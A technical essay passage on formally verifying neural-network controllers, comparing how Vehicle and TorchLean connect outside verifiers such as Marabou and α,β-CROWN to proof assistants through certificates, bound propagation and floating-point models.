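Imandra's automated proof search proved the main steps of the soundness theorem by combining simplification, rewriting and induction in the style of Boyer and Moore's provers. Anyone who accepts the theorem trusts this proof search, which is probably more code than a small LCF-style kernel. A bug in it would matter only if it affected this proof, whereas a bug in an unchecked verifier could affect any query.

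### What a connection to Vehicle would need

Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the soundness theorem to queries about networks, and then, with a certified compiler, to Vehicle specifications. In the 2026 paper by Daggitt and colleagues, Vehicle still does not use certificates. Its Agda export looks up a stored verdict in the cache. Its Imandra export, which would be the natural place to start using certificates, declares the network property as an axiom.

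Marabou would first have to produce a certificate for every query the property depends on. For the car, that means both the low-side and high-side queries, with each certificate cached next to its verdict. A macro or tactic could then run the checker instead of reading the word "holds" from a file, which would also protect against an edited result file or a faulty Marabou release. But if the ratio in the Imandra tests held for the car's first controller, a 20-second search would take about 90 seconds to check. Agda users recheck their files too often to wait that long each time, so the proof assistant would have to save the result.

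The harder part is connecting the equations to the network. In the small example, for any x up to 1, the values b = x, f = max(0, b), a = f − b and y = 2f satisfy all the equations and the ReLU constraint. If y were at least 3, these values would solve the query, which has no solution by the soundness theorem. So y is less than 3. A general version needs a program that turns a network's weights into equations, with a proof that every run of the network gives a solution to them. It also needs a proof, or a check in exact arithmetic, that the starting bounds on the inner variables are correct, since Marabou computes those itself.

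The next step is to derive a theorem about readings in metres from the theorem about queries. For the car, the short proof already sketched for the VNN-LIB query does this. Specifications in general require a verified version of Vehicle's query compiler, including the elimination of variables, which is a much larger job than the checker.

Even then, the exported file only names the controller and doesn't define it. To remove the axiom `safe`, a developer would have to define the controller from its weights inside the proof assistant or assume that it equals the function the equations describe. This assumption would be weaker than `safe` because it concerns only whether some program read a file correctly. Sample runs are also much more likely to expose such a mistake than a narrow violation of `safe`.

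A developer using one of the other three proof assistants must also decide where the checker runs. Rocq could accept the Imandra checker's answer, but only as a postulate, with Imandra in the trusted base. Alternatively, a developer could rewrite the checker in Rocq, prove it sound there and run it inside the logic, as SMTCoq does with certificates from SMT solvers. Desmartin and colleagues think this would be possible in Isabelle/HOL, ACL2, Lean, PVS or Rocq. Isabelle, Rocq and ACL2 already have proofs of Farkas' lemma, so a developer would mainly have to add the tree of splits and make the arithmetic fast enough.

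## TorchLean and certificates checked against a network that Lean can see

To drop the axiom `safe`, a developer needs to define the network inside the proof assistant. TorchLean, a Lean library, starts from such a definition. Robert Joseph George and five colleagues, including Huan Zhang of the α,β-CROWN team, released it in February 2026 and describe it in *TORCHLEAN*. Outside programs can supply bounds on a network's outputs, and Lean normally recomputes those bounds from the weights instead of accepting them as postulates, except with one of TorchLean's file formats.

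### The network as a list of operations

TorchLean stores a network as a graph, written as a numbered list of nodes. Each node has an operation (such as `linear` or `relu`), the numbers of its input nodes, and the shape of its output. The weights are stored separately. A node can use only nodes with smaller numbers, so Lean can compute the network by working down the list, and a proof by induction can follow the same order. Lean also has a mathematical definition of each operation, and the meaning of the graph is the function formed by combining these definitions. The same graph can run on real numbers, on a model of single-precision numbers, or on ranges.

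Developers can write a model in Lean much as they would in PyTorch, and TorchLean translates it into a graph. George and colleagues proved this translation correct for a simple class of programs and left the general case to future work. In a newer method, one added line of Python turns a PyTorch model into a graph. According to the project's overview page, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the checks on such a graph do not prove that it matches the Python program.

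### Intervals first, then lines

The earlier network computes max(0, x) twice and returns the difference y, which is always 0. Suppose x now lies between −1 and 1 and the property is y < 0.75.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, is the range tracking described earlier. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it takes the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the range. Here it shows only that y is at most 1, because the ranges do not record that both neurons depend on the same x.

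The second method, CROWN, bounds each node by two linear functions of x. Over the range from −1 to 1, the ReLU has a bend at 0. The straight line between its end points, 0.5x + 0.5, lies on or above it everywhere. (For a range from l to u that contains 0, this line has slope u/(u − l).) Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below it. To bound y from above, CROWN takes the upper line for the first neuron and subtracts the lower line for the second:

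y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − αx = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5.

With α = 0 the largest value of the right side is 1, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel and y ≤ 0.5, which proves the property. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so an outside program can search for a good one, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser. This is the node-by-node result for α = 0.5:

| Node | Operation | Interval | Lower line | Upper line |
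|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Input x | −1 to 1 | x | x |
| 1 | Two copies of x | −1 to 1 each | x | x |
| 2 | ReLU of both | 0 to 1 each | 0.5x | 0.5x + 0.5 |
| 3 | First minus second | −1 to 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the property were y < 0.25, these lines would not prove it, and the verifier would have to split the range at 0. On the left half both neurons return 0, and on the right half both return x. Neither neuron has a bend inside either half, so the bounds are exact and give y = 0 in both.

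The car's property also needs this kind of cancellation. A developer could add nodes that compute r = 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 − 4, as they would for a second verifier. For the formula y0 = −16·x0 + 8·x1 + 4, interval propagation bounds both y0 and the rest of the sum between −9.75 and 9.75, so it can only show that r lies between −19.5 and 19.5. CROWN keeps the linear functions and finds r = 0 directly. Interval propagation can still prove the property if the developer divides the square of readings into 16 × 16 smaller squares, because the bound on r in each is then about ±1.22, just within the margin of 1.25. A trained controller would need a finer grid, since its hidden layers loosen the intervals further.

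### What an outside verifier supplies

In the stronger of TorchLean's two formats for results from outside verifiers, the certificate is a file containing the nodes' intervals, lower and upper lines, and α values, and optionally a mark for each ReLU. The mark is 1 if the ReLU is active, −1 if it is inactive, and 0 if it could be either.

TorchLean's checker goes through the nodes in order. According to *Verification*, a chapter of TorchLean's guide, it recomputes each node's lines from the earlier nodes' lines and the stored weights, and rejects the file if they differ from the claimed ones by more than a small tolerance. It also checks each mark against the ReLU's input interval. If the file marks a ReLU active while its input ranges from −1 to 2, the checker rejects the file, because an active ReLU's input must be at least 0. Finally, the checker tests whether the last node's bounds imply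 the property. If a faulty verifier claimed y ≤ 0.4 in the example, the checker would compute an upper bound of 0.5 and reject the file.

Lean repeats all the arithmetic, so the only useful outside input is the choice of α values and splits. Marabou's certificates work similarly, but they supply multipliers for equations.

The weaker format records the final result of a search in which α,β-CROWN splits the input box into many smaller boxes, called leaves. For each leaf, the file gives the box, the lower bounds that α,β-CROWN computed, and the corresponding thresholds. Lean checks that each leaf lies inside the overall input box and that at least one of its bounds exceeds its threshold. Lean does not recompute the bounds, and TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* states that the solver "remains trusted" for them. If α,β-CROWN wrote a false bound into the file, the checker would accept it,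 just as Vehicle accepts a false verdict from Marabou.

The documented checks for this format also do not test whether the leaves cover the whole input box. The exporter computes the overall box from the smallest and largest values in the leaves. Leaves from −1 to −0.9 and from 0.9 to 1 would therefore give an overall box from −1 to 1 and pass the listed checks, even though no leaf covers the inputs between −0.9 and 0.9. *TORCHLEAN* describes a fuller design that checks both each leaf's bounds and the coverage.

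### From an accepted certificate to a theorem

The theorem for intervals has the name `cert_encloses_semantics`, and the page that documents it is TorchLean's *Proof-level IBP certificate soundness for the graph dialect*. It has five hypotheses:

- Every node uses only nodes with smaller numbers.
- Every operation is on a list of supported ones.
- Every interval in the certificate is exactly the one that the interval rule gives for that node.
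- Every node's value is the one that its operation gives.
- Every input lies in its interval.

The conclusion is that if a node has both a value and an interval, the value lies in the interval. The proof is by induction on the node numbers. In the example, the last hypothesis puts x between −1 and 1, so both copies are in that range too. The ReLU rule then puts the neurons between 0 and 1, and the rule for weighted sums puts y between −1 and 1. The induction step needs a separate lemma for each supported operation. The supported operations include sums, products, weighted sums, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine, but not convolutions, which are common in image classifiers. TorchLean can run its bound methods on other operations, but the theorem does not apply to them.

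`crown_checker_encloses_semantics` is a similar theorem for CROWN. It takes the soundness of each operation's linear rule as a hypothesis, and separate theorems prove the rules with α values and ReLU marks sound. According to TorchLean's documentation, the rules for curved functions are explicit assumptions.

The interval theorem is about real numbers, but the programs that check certificates normally use Lean's built-in floating-point type, which the kernel cannot reason about. This matters for the third hypothesis, which requires exact equality. The intervals in the example satisfy it because their endpoints are whole numbers. With ordinary trained weights, the computer rounds the endpoints, so a file can pass the check, which allows a tolerance, without satisfying the hypothesis.

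A successful run is therefore not yet a Lean proof. The overview page explains that a guarantee about the network also needs the checker's soundness theorem with its hypotheses, and that a Lean proof needs evidence of acceptance that the kernel has checked. The steps have these statuses:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph | Defined in Lean |
| Translation from a Lean model to a graph | Proved for a simple class of programs |
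| Interval rules for the supported operations | Proved over the real numbers |
| CROWN theorem | Proved, given a sound rule for each operation |
| Run of the checker on a file | Ordinary compiled code, usually in floating point |
| Conversion from ONNX to TorchLean's input file | Assumed (a Python script does it) |
| Lower bounds in the leaf format | Assumed |
| Arithmetic of the real hardware | Assumed |

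### The experiments

George and colleagues tested the bound methods on 30 problems from MNIST-FC, a benchmark of networks that recognise handwritten digits, used in the annual verifier competition. Each run can end only in "safe" or "unknown", because the methods do not search for counterexamples.

| Method | Where it ran | Proved safe | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 |
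| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 |
| CROWN with imported α values | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 |
| α-CROWN | Outside Lean, on a CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 |
| α-CROWN | Outside Lean, on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 |

*TORCHLEAN* presents the Lean rows as verified, but Lean computed them in ordinary double precision, with no proof about the rounding. The imported α values sped up the Lean run but did not help it prove any more problems. The outside program proved seven more, which would count as Lean results only after Lean replayed their certificates. According to George and colleagues, further gains typically need splitting or better bounds on the inner nodes.

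A second experiment used a classifier for 8 × 8 pixel images of digits, with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layer. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and the Lean checker certified for 318 images that no change of up to 0.02 in each input could alter the answer. A check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. These results are weak evidence about larger networks, because this classifier has no ReLUs to approximate.

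The third experiment concerns the conditions under which a neural controller stabilises a system. One stage searches for inputs that violate these conditions. With a network of width 100, this stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with its exact model of single-precision arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean also computed an upper bound of 0.1869 on the violation over a small box of inputs. A bound above zero probably doesn't prove that the controller is stable there, so the run mainly shows that the parts work together.

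### From the Lean model to the chip

Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are too opaque for proofs, so TorchLean defines its own single-precision arithmetic in Lean, bit by bit, including infinities and the other special values. George and colleagues proved that, as long as no result overflows, each basic operation in this model gives the exact real result rounded to single precision. This extends to whole expressions, with one rounding per operation.

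Newer versions can also bound the total error. The project's overview page describes a tactic that reads the Lean code of an operation and proves a bound on its rounding error. For the car, such a bound could supply the missing step in the argument that uses the stricter margin of 1.24.

That the car's chip follows the model is a separate assumption. TorchLean lets a developer name it, as `RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec`, and a theorem about the deployed network then takes it as a hypothesis. The assumption can fail because some chips replace very small numbers with zero, some merge a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding, and some add long sums in a different order. These differences can have a large effect. For example, the number d from the earlier examples is 0 or 1 depending on the order of addition. The floating-point standard also does not fix the results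 of functions such as tanh, so they can differ between software libraries.

George and colleagues leave to future work the proof that a particular device and its software match the model. The software has to either interpret the graph or run code generated from it.

### The same points in Vehicle and TorchLean

| | Vehicle | TorchLean |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof assistant has of the network | A name and a type | Every operation and weight |
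| Effect of a false outside result | A false postulate | Lean rejects it, except in the leaf format |
| Search for a proof | Marabou, which can split on every ReLU | Bounds in Lean, or an outside program |
| Largest reported success | Over 20,000 nodes in about 20 seconds | 6 of 30 MNIST-FC problems |
| Proof assistants | Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Imandra | Lean |

The two size figures are hard to compare. Vehicle's car controller has two inputs, while TorchLean's digit networks take an image as input, and Lean does the arithmetic for every layer. A network like the vancomycin controller, with 193 ReLUs, would be a fairer test of TorchLean, but nobody appears to have tried one in it. Making the weights visible to Lean also brings back the problem that led Vehicle's developers to keep networks outside the proof assistant, because a theorem that the kernel checks in full needs the weights in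 the kernel too.

A developer can state any property of the graph in Lean, including nonlinear ones that Vehicle rejects. The automatic methods only give bounds, though, which may not be enough to prove the property. TorchLean can also bound the first and second derivatives of some networks, which Marabou's queries cannot express. George and colleagues use these derivative bounds to assess how far networks that approximate solutions of physical equations are from satisfying those equations.

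The system proof need not depend on the weights even when the network is visible to Lean, because a developer could split the proof in Lean as in Isabelle. TorchLean has no example of such a split for a car or a drug pump. Getting from a passed check to a theorem about ψ would still require the kernel-checked evidence.

Bringing TorchLean's approach to Rocq would take more work than adding a proof assistant to Vehicle, because a developer would have to rebuild the tensors, the graph semantics, the bound rules and their soundness proofs. The external verifiers and the certificate files could stay as they are.

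### Other projects in Lean and Rocq

ny, a neural network verifier with an optional layer of Lean proofs, checks its results instead of postulating them. By its own account, it writes certificates with exact fractions, so no rounding enters, and they contain the same kind of multipliers as Marabou's. A separate program, Clean, then replays them. The developers switch certificates off for competitions in order to settle more problems, so a competition score for ny would not show how many of its verdicts come with a certificate.

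LeanCert proves numerical inequalities, such as log 2 < 0.7, in Lean. An untrusted search proposes the evidence, and a checker with a soundness proof tests it. LeanCert has two ways to turn "the checker returned true" into a Lean theorem. In kernel mode, the kernel runs the checker. In native mode, which is the default, Lean compiles the checker and runs it as an ordinary program, which adds the compiler and the runtime to the trusted base. The kernel may be too slow for a checker that must go through thousands of leaves, and a developer would then have to accept the larger trusted base.

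*TORCHLEAN* cites a formally verified network converter for Rocq by Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov (2025). The converter would supply the network definition that Vehicle's Rocq export leaves out, but no verdict about the network, so a developer would still need a checker in Rocq to prove `safe` for it.
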